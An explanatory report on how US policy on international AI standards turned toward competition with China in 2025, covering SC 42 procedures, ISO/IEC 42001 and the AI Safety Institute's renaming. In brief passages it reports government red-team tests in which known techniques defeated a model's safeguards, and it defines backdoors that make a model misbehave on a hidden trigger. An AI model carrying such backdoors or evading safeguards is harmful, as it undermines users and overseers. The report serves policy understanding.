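# How US policy on AI standards turned toward competition with China in 2025

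## How international AI standards are made and why governments compete over them

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are documents that set out agreed requirements, methods or terms for building, testing, selling and using AI systems. Companies, engineers and governments write them together in international organisations. In 2025 the Trump administration made this work part of US competition with China. It renamed the US AI Safety Institute, a federal unit that tested advanced AI models, as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and told it to secure US dominance of international AI standards. The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on July 23, 2025, directs officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. How far officials can carry out these instructions depends on who drafts the standards and who votes on them.

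### How a voluntary document gains force

Technical standards are usually voluntary when they are published. A standard becomes binding only when a government or a customer requires it.

Legislators can give a standard legal force by citing it in a law. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva organisations that publish standards for most industries, anticipate this. On the cover of the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC (2023) reminded readers that national regulations might one day refer to such texts. International standards also have a special status under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, as ISO/IEC (2026) note in their shared rulebook, the *ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1*. Governments that sign the agreement commit to basing their technical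 regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a country with a conflicting rule may have to justify it to its trading partners.

Contracts can have much the same effect without any law. Customers increasingly ask AI suppliers for documented proof of how they govern their systems, according to DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, though DQS is a certification firm that benefits from this demand. Governments are larger buyers, and a ministry that requires a standard in a tender shuts out bidders who cannot show that they meet it.

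A de facto standard is a technology or practice that becomes the norm without a vote, because most people use it. Adobe's PDF format spread this way in the 1990s and became a formal ISO standard only in 2008. A government can help its companies' technology become a de facto standard by promoting sales and exports, but to shape a formal standard, it needs people who will sit on committees for years.

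### Who drafts and who votes

The members of ISO and IEC are called national bodies, with one per country in each organisation. The two organisations share a subcommittee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), the subcommittee had 49 participating members and 26 observers in September 2025, with more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects. Participating members (P-members) must vote on the subcommittee's ballots and contribute to its meetings. Observers (O-members) receive the documents and may comment.

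P-members appoint experts, who draft the standards in working groups. Under the Directives, these experts act in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. The chair must also set aside any national position and has no vote. Each country has one vote, but the Directives set no general limit on how many experts it may send, although a committee can impose a limit. A country whose companies pay for many engineers to attend can therefore do far more of the drafting than its single vote suggests.

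The United States holds the main administrative posts in SC 42. ISO lists the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) as the subcommittee's secretariat and Wael Diab, an American, as its chair until the end of 2027. The secretariat nominates the next chair, and the parent committee must approve the choice by a two-thirds vote. The 2026 Directives encourage secretariats to consider candidates from other countries. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) lists convenors from Canada, the United States, Ireland, Japan and China for SC 42's five main working groups.

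The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) works differently because it is a UN agency. *Countering China's Growing Influence at the International Telecommunication Union* (Schaefer and Pletka, 2022), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, describes the ITU's structure and argues that Washington should resist China there. The ITU has 193 member states. Companies, universities and other organisations pay to join the study groups that draft its standards, but they lack the voting powers of governments. The standards, which the ITU calls "recommendations", are not binding. Every four years, most recently in November 2026, the member states hold a conference to set policy and elect the senior officials.

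The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose best-known standards are those behind Wi-Fi. Individual engineers or companies, rather than countries, join its working groups, draft the standards and vote on them. IEEE and the ITU also take part in SC 42 as liaison organisations, along with the European Commission and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). These liaison organisations can comment, propose new projects and send experts, but they cannot vote.

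### How ISO and IEC approve a standard

The current procedure comes from the 2026 edition of the Directives, which ISO (2026) scheduled to take effect on October 5, 2026. This edition replaces separate supplements for ISO, IEC and their joint committee. A standard normally goes through six stages.

1. Proposal. A national body, a liaison organisation or another eligible proposer submits a new project. The P-members have 12 weeks to vote, or eight if the chair shortens the ballot. The project needs the support of two-thirds of the P-members voting, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of those supporters must promise experts. A vote against the project does not count unless it comes with a written reason.
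2. Preparation. A working group writes a draft and revises it until the experts reach consensus.
3. Committee draft. Members of the subcommittee have at least eight weeks to comment, and the subcommittee must respond to every comment. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. Enquiry. Every national body, including those outside SC 42, has 12 weeks to vote on the draft.
5. Approval. If the draft passes but the experts then make technical changes, the national bodies normally vote again, for six weeks, on a final text that nobody may alter technically. A draft that passes without such changes goes straight to publication.
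6. Publication. ISO and IEC correct any remaining errors and issue the standard within six weeks.

A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months lapses automatically, with one possible extension of up to a year.

These rules define "consensus" as general agreement without sustained opposition on matters of substance from any important part of the interests concerned. The chair judges whether consensus exists. Objectors have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto.

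At the enquiry and approval stages, a vote count rather than the chair's judgement decides whether a draft advances. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members must be in favour, and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast may be against. Neither calculation includes abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. A government that opposes a draft for political reasons therefore needs a technical objection for its country's negative vote to count.

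If all 49 P-members of SC 42 vote on a draft and no other country does, the two-thirds rule requires 33 votes in favour, which would allow 16 against. The one-quarter limit on negative votes is stricter. It allows only 12, so 13 members can block a draft that the other 36, or 73%, support. The number needed to block a draft changes with turnout.

| Who votes | Fewest opponents that can block | Rule that stops the draft |
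|---|---|---|
| All 49 P-members, nobody else | 13 | One-quarter limit |
| 34 P-members, with 15 abstaining | 9 | One-quarter limit |
| All 49 P-members, plus 20 other national bodies in favour | 17 P-members | Two-thirds requirement |
| All 49 P-members in favour, with every opponent outside the subcommittee | 17 other national bodies | One-quarter limit |

For some projects that SC 42 shares with other committees, ISO has decided to count the votes of P-members from every committee involved, with one vote per country.

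Under these rules, no single country can block a standard or pass one alone. A bloc of nine to 17 countries can stop a draft, but the draft's supporters can then revise the text and offer it as a Technical Specification, a lower-ranking document that may still contain requirements. This needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting, so the 13 opponents in the first example could not prevent it.

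Close votes may be uncommon, since the chair is supposed to send out a draft only once the members broadly agree. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 22's *Ballot Information* (2023) shows the same two tests already in use in a vote on a standard about vulnerabilities in programming languages. All 16 P-members voting were in favour, and none of the 17 national bodies voting was against. A government that wants to influence the content of a standard would probably do better to focus on the working group than on the ballot.

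### ISO/IEC 42001, a finished standard

ISO/IEC 42001 took about four years to develop. SC 42 set up an advisory group on the idea in October 2019, approved a study justifying the project in April 2020 and approved the project plan that October. The final vote ran from October 6 to December 1, 2023, and IEC (2023) gives December 18 as the publication date. Counting from the October 2020 meeting, the final vote began only weeks before what is now the 36-month limit.

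The 51-page standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to control its work. The organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat risks, assess the impact of its AI systems, audit itself and have its managers review the results. An annex lists controls to choose from. The standard does not set a minimum score for a model or forbid a particular use, so a company could meet it with a mediocre AI system if it managed the system in the prescribed way.

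National and regional bodies have since adopted the text. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology* lists a 2026 edition from the Slovenian Institute for Standardization, with the "EN" prefix that marks a European standard. SC 42 has also published requirements for the firms that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

### Standards bodies and governance bodies

ISO, IEC, the ITU and IEEE are standards bodies, which draft and approve technical standards. The G7, the OECD and the UN General Assembly are governance bodies, which issue principles, codes or declarations. Diplomats negotiate a G7 declaration over weeks or months, and its wording can stay loose enough for every leader to sign, whereas a standard has to be precise enough for an auditor to check.

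US documents from 2025 treat technical standard-setting and diplomacy on AI governance together. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the Action Plan on using the US position in "international diplomatic and standard-setting bodies" to promote American approaches to AI governance. ANSI put the passage under the heading "International standardization", although most of it concerns governance. An administration can change its position on a UN resolution overnight by sending new instructions to its diplomats, but changing a draft in SC 42 takes several years and requires engineers with technical arguments.

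The ITU issues standards and also organises the AI for Good summit, which it calls the leading UN platform for dialogue on AI (ITU, 2025). The summit drew more than 11,000 delegates from 170 countries in 2025.

### Who speaks for the United States

The US member of ISO and IEC is ANSI, a private non-profit organisation through which companies and individual experts take part. ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was an open call for Americans to join the work of SC 42. The State Department represents the country in the ITU, where governments vote. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, acts as technical adviser but has no vote in ISO, IEC or the ITU. It contributes research and people, including Wo Chang, a NIST scientist who used to lead SC 42's working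 group on data. A president can direct the State Department and NIST but not ANSI's members, so any plan to dominate SC 42 depends heavily on whether US companies think the meetings are worth their engineers' time.

### What governments stand to gain

The most general reason governments care about AI standards is market access. If foreign regulators and buyers adopt a standard that fits a country's products, its exporters can sell abroad without redesigning them. Compliance also costs less for firms that work the way a standard requires. A large company that already keeps risk assessments and audit records can meet ISO/IEC 42001 fairly cheaply, whereas a small supplier may have to hire staff and pay an outside auditor. Governments therefore have an interest in standards that resemble what their own firms already do.

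Patents can bring in money directly. Some standards are impossible to follow without using a patented invention, and the owner of such a "standard-essential" patent can charge everyone who applies the standard. Schaefer and Pletka cite an estimate of $20 billion for worldwide royalties on standard-essential 5G patents in 2020. ISO and IEC ask patent holders to offer licences on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which limits the price but still lets them collect royalties. The prospect of royalties is a much stronger motive in telecommunications than in the AI standards that SC 42 has produced so far. ISO and IEC had received no notice of any patent necessary for ISO/IEC 42001, as would be expected for a text about policies and audits. Specifications for how AI systems connect and exchange data would be more likely to involve such patents.

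Drafters build values into a standard when they decide what to define, measure or leave out. At its first meeting, SC 42 resolved to add societal concerns to its programme, after a review by ISO's technical management board. ISO/IEC 42001 accordingly requires impact assessments. Governments disagree about what terms such as "societal concerns" should cover. A specification for facial recognition cameras that listed ethnicity among the attributes to record would make surveillance by ethnicity easier wherever the cameras were sold, including in countries that had sent nobody to the drafting meetings.

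## US policy before 2025: concern about China and the creation of the AI Safety Institute

Before 2025, US policy on AI standards was concerned first with competition and later also with safety. In February 2019, during his first term, Donald Trump made leadership in AI standards a federal aim. Federal documents on AI standards alluded to China that year, and the White House named it in a standards strategy in 2023. The work on safety took shape after Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023 and his administration created the AI Safety Institute.

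### The 2019 order and NIST's plan

Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), on February 11 of that year. The order committed the United States to "drive development of appropriate technical standards" so that new AI industries could form and existing ones could adopt the technology. Trump wanted the standards to make AI systems harder to attack and to reflect federal priorities for innovation and public trust. He gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal involvement in developing them.

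The order does not name China, although it refers to "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". Mayer Brown's *President Trump Launches AI Strategy for Federal Government* (2019) interpreted the order as an implicit acknowledgement of growing competition. However, the order mentions rival nations only when discussing the protection of American technology and the country's advantage in it, not in its passages on standards.

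NIST came closer to linking AI standards to competition with China in its August 2019 plan, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, which drew on 97 written comments and a workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST wrote that some governments, which it did not name, manage standards work centrally and use it for industrial policy, sometimes at the expense of an open market. It recommended that officials track foreign governments' standards strategies and exchange information with "like-minded countries". It also warned that standards written without enough American involvement could shut US companies out of markets.

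Even so, NIST kept the government in a supporting role. Companies would continue to lead the drafting, while agencies contributed expertise, explained their needs and cited the finished standards in regulations and purchases. The plan ranked four levels of involvement, from monitoring a committee to leading it by editing drafts or running the group. Trump had asked for a list of the standards bodies that agencies should join to support US leadership. NIST listed the work under way at many standards bodies but deliberately gave none priority, leaving each agency to choose.

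The plan set out nine areas for AI standards: terminology, data, human interaction, metrics, networking, performance testing, safety, risk management and trustworthiness. Safety was on the federal list four years before the AI Safety Institute existed, but NIST considered safety a young field that needed research before much standardisation. General-purpose chatbots had not yet reached the public, and many of NIST's examples were driverless vehicles, medical software and robots.

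### The 2023 strategy names China

Biden's officials were more direct in the White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), published on May 4. They accused China of trying to undermine long-standing procedures to dominate future markets. According to the strategy, Beijing used investment and economic pressure to "cajole or compel support" for its proposals and steered work towards the bodies where it had most influence. They also said that in some sectors it used proxy companies to promote detailed standards that would entrench its position, whatever their technical merit.

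The White House gave no example of a proposal, committee or vote to support these serious charges. It also hedged the charge of economic pressure with the words "is seen as". The figures in the strategy concern American participation, so they are a reason to send more Americans to meetings but not evidence of Chinese misconduct. NIST had examined a selection of committees in 2019 and found that US organisations led participation in IEEE but lagged far behind in the ITU's standards arm. Americans also held 10% fewer leadership positions in ISO in 2021 than in 2016.

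Six days after the strategy appeared, NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, gave a House committee a calmer account. She testified that Americans still held more leadership positions than the Chinese, although China now had many participants in many forums. *Rep. Posey Warns of China Taking Lead in ISO Standardization*, a page from the Coalition for Prosperous America, a trade advocacy group, also reports that when she was asked which Chinese standards other countries were adopting, she said the government did not track that. Officials therefore lacked one of the more useful measures of the Chinese influence that worried them.

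The White House's answer to China was to strengthen the existing American system. It promised to renew a "rules-based and private sector-led approach" and argued that autocratic governments would like to see the country abandon it. The strategy had four objectives:

- more money for research that feeds into standards;
- wider American participation;
- a larger workforce with standards skills;
- fair procedures that are open to more countries.

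Some US policies had made it harder to take part in standards work. The Commerce Department had revised an export control rule in 2022 so that companies could release certain technology and software in that work, and the White House now promised to look at shortening visa waits for people attending priority meetings in the United States. It also acknowledged that companies sometimes stay away for commercial reasons, such as when a technology is too new to standardise or a firm wants to protect its secrets.

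AI was only one of the strategy's eight priority technologies, which also included semiconductors, biotechnology and quantum computing. The White House wrote that AI must develop "in a trustworthy and risk-managed manner" but did not create a separate programme for AI standards.

Outside readers agreed that China was the strategy's main concern but disagreed about its diagnosis of the problem. *Biden's battle for technology standards* (2023), a commentary in The Strategist, which is published by an Australian security think tank, presented the strategy as a government-wide answer to China's growing influence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, accepted that Chinese conduct raised legitimate concerns, especially in the ITU. But its *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Strategy for Technical Standards* (2023) called the administration's understanding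 of standards, and of the challenge from both China and the European Union, "incomplete and flawed". It warned that a mistaken diagnosis could weaken the American role that the strategy was supposed to protect.

The White House followed with an implementation plan on July 26, 2024, the *U.S. Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (2024), subtitled "Implementation Roadmap". The plan again does not name China and refers only to a changing international landscape. It is mostly a list of administrative tasks. Agencies were to record which committees their staff attended, train more people and encourage researchers with federal grants to take part in standards work. The first tasks had to be funded from existing budgets, and the longer-term ones depended on money from Congress. The plan contains little about AI beyond its place on the list of technologies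 and a passage on its social effects.

### Executive Order 14110 and the AI Safety Institute

The safety strand began with Executive Order 14110, which covered much more than safety. Biden signed it on October 30, 2023, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises measures on innovation, privacy, discrimination by algorithms and disruption to jobs. In the order, the White House warned that irresponsible use of AI had already intensified existing inequities and caused new kinds of discrimination.

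The main new duty for companies building the largest models was to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. Section 11(b) required the Commerce Department to prepare a plan for promoting AI standards internationally.

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the AI Safety Institute two days later, on the first day of an international summit on AI safety in Britain. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST, along with a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and other organisations. The Institute had no statute of its own, so a later commerce secretary could change its name and priorities without new legislation.

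The Institute's mission was scientific. NIST wrote in *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024) that the purpose of the Institute and its consortium was to "build the science necessary for safe, secure, and trustworthy development and use of AI". The Institute's own strategy, from May 2024, started from the premises that the benefits of AI depend on safety and that safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance the research, spread good safety practices and support other organisations working on the problem, and did not include winning influence in standards bodies.

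In July 2024 the Institute published its first draft guidance, which was voluntary and covered the deliberate misuse of powerful models. The Institute recommended that developers anticipate how someone might use a model to help make biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or produce sexual images of children, and that they measure and manage those risks before release.

On August 29, 2024, the Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American AI companies. Each company agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their public release. The Institute would test the models, do research with the companies and suggest safety improvements, in cooperation with its British counterpart. These agreements were voluntary too and gave the Institute no power to delay or block a release.

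The two institutes published their first joint test in November 2024, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested its abilities in biology, cyber operations, and software and AI development. They also tried to get around its safeguards, and the American testers found that publicly known techniques defeated the built-in ones in most cases. A joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December. Each report covered one American model at one point in time, and neither set a pass mark that other developers could apply.

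### NIST's plan for international AI standards

In July 2024, NIST released an engagement plan that fulfilled Section 11(b) and partly addressed the lack of an agreed method for testing models. The plan sorted possible subjects for international standards by how urgently they were needed and how mature the science was. NIST had received more than 65 comments on AI standards before drafting the plan and 57 on the draft, and had discussed the text with the Institute's consortium.

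| NIST's assessment | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Urgent and ready | Terminology; testing methods and metrics; the origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; sharing information about systems and data; training data; incident response |
| Needed, but more scientific work or maturity required | Energy and other resource use; checks that products or organisations meet a standard; shared test datasets |
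| Needed, but foundational research required | Explaining AI outputs; arranging work between people and AI; comparing AI hardware |

NIST put a subject in the first group if at least one part of it had a sound basis, so the group included parts that were less ready. Tests for bias were fairly mature, but red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, might need more study, as might the choice of tests for safety risks. Much of the Institute's work with OpenAI and Anthropic was in these less mature areas. Its methods might eventually have contributed to an SC 42 standard, but probably not soon.

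NIST also expected standards to respond to social concerns. Since governments would disagree about which concerns mattered, it suggested starting from international agreements that many had already accepted, including human rights treaties. It wanted more participants from low- and middle-income countries and proposed training, translations and foreign aid to help them. NIST reissued the plan in April 2025. The reissued version, *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts, 2025), describes the changes as minor editorial updates.

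### The International Network of AI Safety Institutes

The United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on November 20 and 21, 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which served as the first chair. China was not a member. The group aimed to coordinate research, develop common approaches to testing and help more countries take part. It later became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

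The members tried out a joint test of an AI model and agreed on a statement about how to assess the risks of advanced systems. They did not draft technical standards, and nothing they agreed on was binding. Their cooperation could still influence standards indirectly, because government scientists who have already compared methods are more likely to bring similar proposals to a standards committee.

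### US policy at the end of 2024

At the end of 2024, officials treated standards both as neutral tools and as a source of national advantage. NIST argued that a standard would spread widely only if people saw it as neutral, "without favoring specific nations" or technical solutions. The White House had also called for standards that would "reflect our values" and help US industry compete on equal terms. Officials seem to have assumed that American proposals tend to win when committees judge them on technical merit, which would make these aims compatible. They often spoke of leadership, but none of these documents made dominating international standards a goal.

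The government wanted to test for risks from what a model could do or how people could misuse it. In October 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum directing the Institute to examine whether leading models could aid cyberattacks, speed up development of biological or chemical weapons, or carry out malicious actions autonomously. National security was therefore part of the Institute's work before Trump returned to office. Both the wider programme under Executive Order 14110 and NIST's priorities for standards addressed bias and discrimination. The Institute had published no test of a Chinese model, nor any test for political bias or foreign propaganda.

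Policy on China combined criticism with some willingness to cooperate. The 2023 strategy, which made accusations about Chinese conduct in standards bodies, was still in effect. But Executive Order 14110 directed officials to promote AI safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors", and China and the United States had both signed a declaration on AI risks at the British summit in November 2023. NIST did not name China in the objectives, priorities or recommended actions of its engagement plan.

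Allies were central to both strands, as partners in testing models and in defending open procedures. The White House wrote in the roadmap that talks between governments were "not intended to encourage bloc voting" or to settle technical outcomes in advance. This mattered in a committee like SC 42, where a minority voting together can block a draft. Yet the administration was already trying to gather countries that might vote its way. The same roadmap described a State Department project to increase the number of countries aligned with the US vision, and aid programmes to bring poorer countries' views into line with the strategy.

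## January to June 2025: from safety institute to standards center

Donald Trump returned to the presidency on January 20, 2025, and revoked Executive Order 14110 the same day. The revocation left the AI Safety Institute in place (Fortune, 2025), but without the policy it had been created to serve. Over the next four and a half months, its director left, the press reported plans for mass layoffs at NIST, and officials worked on a new identity for the Institute. On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name it kept until autumn 2026. One of the six tasks he gave it was to help ensure "U.S. dominance of international AI standards".

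### The January orders and DeepSeek-R1

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order and 77 other orders and measures through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In its introduction he attacked Biden's policies on diversity, immigration and climate but gave no specific reason for cancelling the AI order. He also told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memorandums and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. These included the October 2024 memorandum on AI, which set out the Institute's duties in detail.

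Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order made it US policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", whereas his 2019 order had referred to leadership. Trump gave his advisers 180 days to write what became the AI Action Plan. He also told them to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever hindered the new policy. The order does not mention the Institute, China or technical standards. Its only requirement for the content of AI systems is that they be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

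On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed nearly as well as the best American models, apparently at a much lower cost, and anyone could download it. The technology investor Marc Andreessen called R1 the US industry's "Sputnik moment". US technology shares fell sharply on January 27. In a March 2025 commentary, Brookings, a Washington think tank, suggested that investors no longer believed that the US had a substantial lead or that AI required huge spending on computing power.

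Some in Washington treated DeepSeek as a security problem. Lawmakers proposed keeping it off government phones and computers, and the Navy warned its personnel against using it at all, according to NBC News' *Trump administration cuts 'Safety' from AI Safety Institute*.

DeepSeek's implications for the Institute were less clear, because officials could treat the arrival of a close rival as a reason to remove anything that might slow American companies or as a reason to keep a team that knew how to test AI models. Brookings accepted that the shock might justify reviewing US policy but argued that the Institute should become a permanent part of the Action Plan. DeepSeek may well help explain why Lutnick gave the Center so much work on foreign models in June, but it probably did not cause the turn towards "dominance", since Trump had signed Executive Order 14179 four days before share prices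 fell.

### The Paris speech and the British renaming

Vice President JD Vance set out the administration's view of AI on February 11 at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the 2023 British summit on AI safety. Reuters had reported that none of the Institute's staff would attend. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said (The Washington Times, 2025).

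The law firm Mintz listed his four priorities in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025):

- to make American AI technology the global gold standard;
- to avoid excessive regulation;
- to remove ideological bias from AI;
- to promote growth that benefits workers.

Vance seems to have used "gold standard" to mean technology that other countries would choose to use, which is closer to a de facto standard than to anything SC 42 publishes. In the part of the speech reproduced in Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, he said the United States had every component of the "full AI stack", from chip design to applications. The administration later built an export programme around the same idea.

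Vance also objected to foreign regulation of AI and asked for international rules that would foster the technology rather than strangle it. He accused "hostile foreign adversaries" of using AI to "rewrite history, surveil users and censor speech", according to the transcript in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, and promised that the administration would block such efforts. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but that the United States did not. Lutnick later made both complaints, about foreign regulation and about adversaries' AI, part of the Center's work.

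On February 14, before the US renamed its own AI safety institute, UK Technology Secretary Peter Kyle announced that Britain's AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would study serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. It also gained a team to study criminal misuse.

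Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. But Fortune (2025) reported that Kyle had struck "a very similar note" to Vance. Brad Carson, president of the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement, "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on" (MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

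Kyle (2025) explained the limits of the change in a February 24 letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. He wrote that other programmes in his department would deal with bias, and that he had told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He also warned that future risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. The British institute therefore gave up its work on bias but still had a political instruction to consider AI systems that might cause unintended harm.

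### The Institute's uncertain spring

The Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February that she would step down. On February 19, Axios and Bloomberg reported that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. Fortune responded to the reports by describing the Institute as "effectively done for". Opponents of the cuts were already defending the Institute in terms of competition. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that eliminating it would do nothing to make American AI companies more competitive, and the magazine put some of the criticism under the heading "A gift to China".

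The Institute narrowly avoided major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

Meanwhile, NIST had changed the terms on which it sought help from outside researchers. *Tech Industry Tried Reducing AI Bias*, an Associated Press article carried by Broadband Breakfast, describes the new document, which the AP obtained. NIST had deleted mentions of AI fairness, safety and "responsible AI", and now told scientists to concentrate on "reducing ideological bias" in a way that would "enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The last phrase closely follows the wording of Executive Order 14179, so the January policy had reached NIST's working documents before Lutnick announced anything.

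NIST still asked for research on bias, but under Trump the word meant political slant. Under Biden it had meant discrimination by algorithms, for example against job applicants. The Associated Press report does not establish whether any researcher abandoned a project because of the new terms.

The administration was also collecting public comments for the Action Plan. In March, OpenAI, which had agreed in 2024 to let the Institute test its models, proposed keeping the Institute but "reimagining" it as a "single, efficient 'front door' to the federal government" for American AI companies. Under the proposal, the government would coordinate its experts on national security and economic competitiveness. Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive and a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, quoted the proposal in his newsletter, carvao, and saw a similarity between it and the Institute's renaming.

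Carvão and two Harvard students later analysed all 10,068 comments in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025). They reported that fewer than half (41%) of submissions from large technology companies supported "accelerationism", meaning fast development with few restrictions. Nearly 94% of civil society respondents emphasised the public interest, responsible AI and safety. These figures describe attitudes to AI policy in general, so they do not show how many respondents wanted to keep the Institute.

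Axios reported on May 29 that the Institute would become the Center for AI Safety and Leadership, but Lutnick announced a different name five days later. An Axios source had seen an early draft of the press release, which gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work.

### What Lutnick told the Center to do

The U.S. Department of Commerce announced the new mandate in a press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The best comparison is section 3.3 of the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), where Biden had listed the Institute's duties. The memorandum is a long presidential directive and the press release fills about a page, so a subject Lutnick left out may have been a lower priority rather than forbidden.

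| The Center's tasks, June 2025 | The Institute's former mandate | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Write guidelines on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards | Write guidance on risks to safety, security and trustworthiness | Kept, but narrowed to security |
| Make voluntary agreements with companies and test models for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Do the same, and also test for autonomous behaviour and risks to civil rights | Mostly kept; autonomy and civil rights dropped |
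| Assess US and adversary AI, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition | Develop ways to measure models' general abilities | Mostly new |
| Look for security flaws and malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI | No equivalent | New |
| Coordinate testing with defence, intelligence and other agencies | Work with largely the same agencies | Kept |
| Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and help ensure US dominance of international AI standards | Support international cooperation on AI safety | New aims |

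Lutnick introduced the tasks by complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". It is unclear which standards he meant, because the Institute's guidance and its agreements with companies were voluntary, and Trump had already revoked Biden's requirement that companies report on their largest models. Carvão called the language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick also promised that AI systems would remain secure to "our national security standards".

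The Center was to write guidelines and best practices "to measure and improve the security of AI systems". Biden had asked for guidance on safety, security and trustworthiness, including how to stop people from using models to harass or impersonate others. Lutnick's statement used the word "safety" only in the Institute's old name. Security mostly concerns attackers, such as a hacker who steals a model or a terrorist who uses one, while safety also covers unintended harm.

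The second half of this task, helping industry develop voluntary standards, continued a role that NIST had described in 2019. Lutnick told the Center to share this role with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and other parts of the agency.

The two mandates are most alike on agreements and tests. Biden had told the Institute to lead voluntary, unclassified tests for risks "relating to cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks". Lutnick kept the voluntary agreements, the unclassified tests and the first three of those risks. He allowed for agreements with independent evaluators as well as developers.

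Lutnick did not mention autonomy. The 2024 memorandum had required the Institute to test for it and to find out whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models. Lutnick asked the Center to focus on "demonstrable risks", and a company could argue that the danger of an AI system acting against its users' wishes was still too speculative to count. But he introduced his list of risks with "such as", so the Center's scientists could still study autonomy if they found a way to demonstrate the risk. The instruction to test for privacy, discrimination and other civil rights problems also disappeared.

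The Center would also be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. In October 2024 the White House had already called the Institute "U.S. industry's primary port of contact" in the government. Carvão and his co-authors connected the new mission with OpenAI's later request for a "front door", which may have helped persuade the administration to keep this role.

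Lutnick asked the Center to assess the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary AI systems", how widely people were adopting foreign systems, and "the state of international AI competition". Biden had asked for benchmarks of models' abilities in science, mathematics, programming and reasoning, and the Center could use such tests for the new comparisons. Biden had given the study of America's competitive position to the National Economic Council, a group of White House economic advisers, but the Center now had to report on competition as well as on AI's dangers.

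Measuring adoption would also fill a gap that NIST's director acknowledged in 2023, when she told Congress that the government did not track which Chinese standards other countries used. The new task covers the use of AI systems, so it bears on de facto rather than formal standards.

The Center was to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". A backdoor is a hidden instruction or trigger that makes an AI model misbehave in circumstances the backdoor's maker has chosen. Lutnick did not name China, but similar concerns led lawmakers and the Navy to act against DeepSeek. The Center later published tests of DeepSeek's models.

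It is reasonable to look for covert misbehaviour in any model, including an American one whose developers have made a mistake. Lutnick raised it only in connection with adversaries, though he said elsewhere in the statement that the Commerce Department would identify vulnerabilities and threats in systems "developed in the U.S. and abroad".

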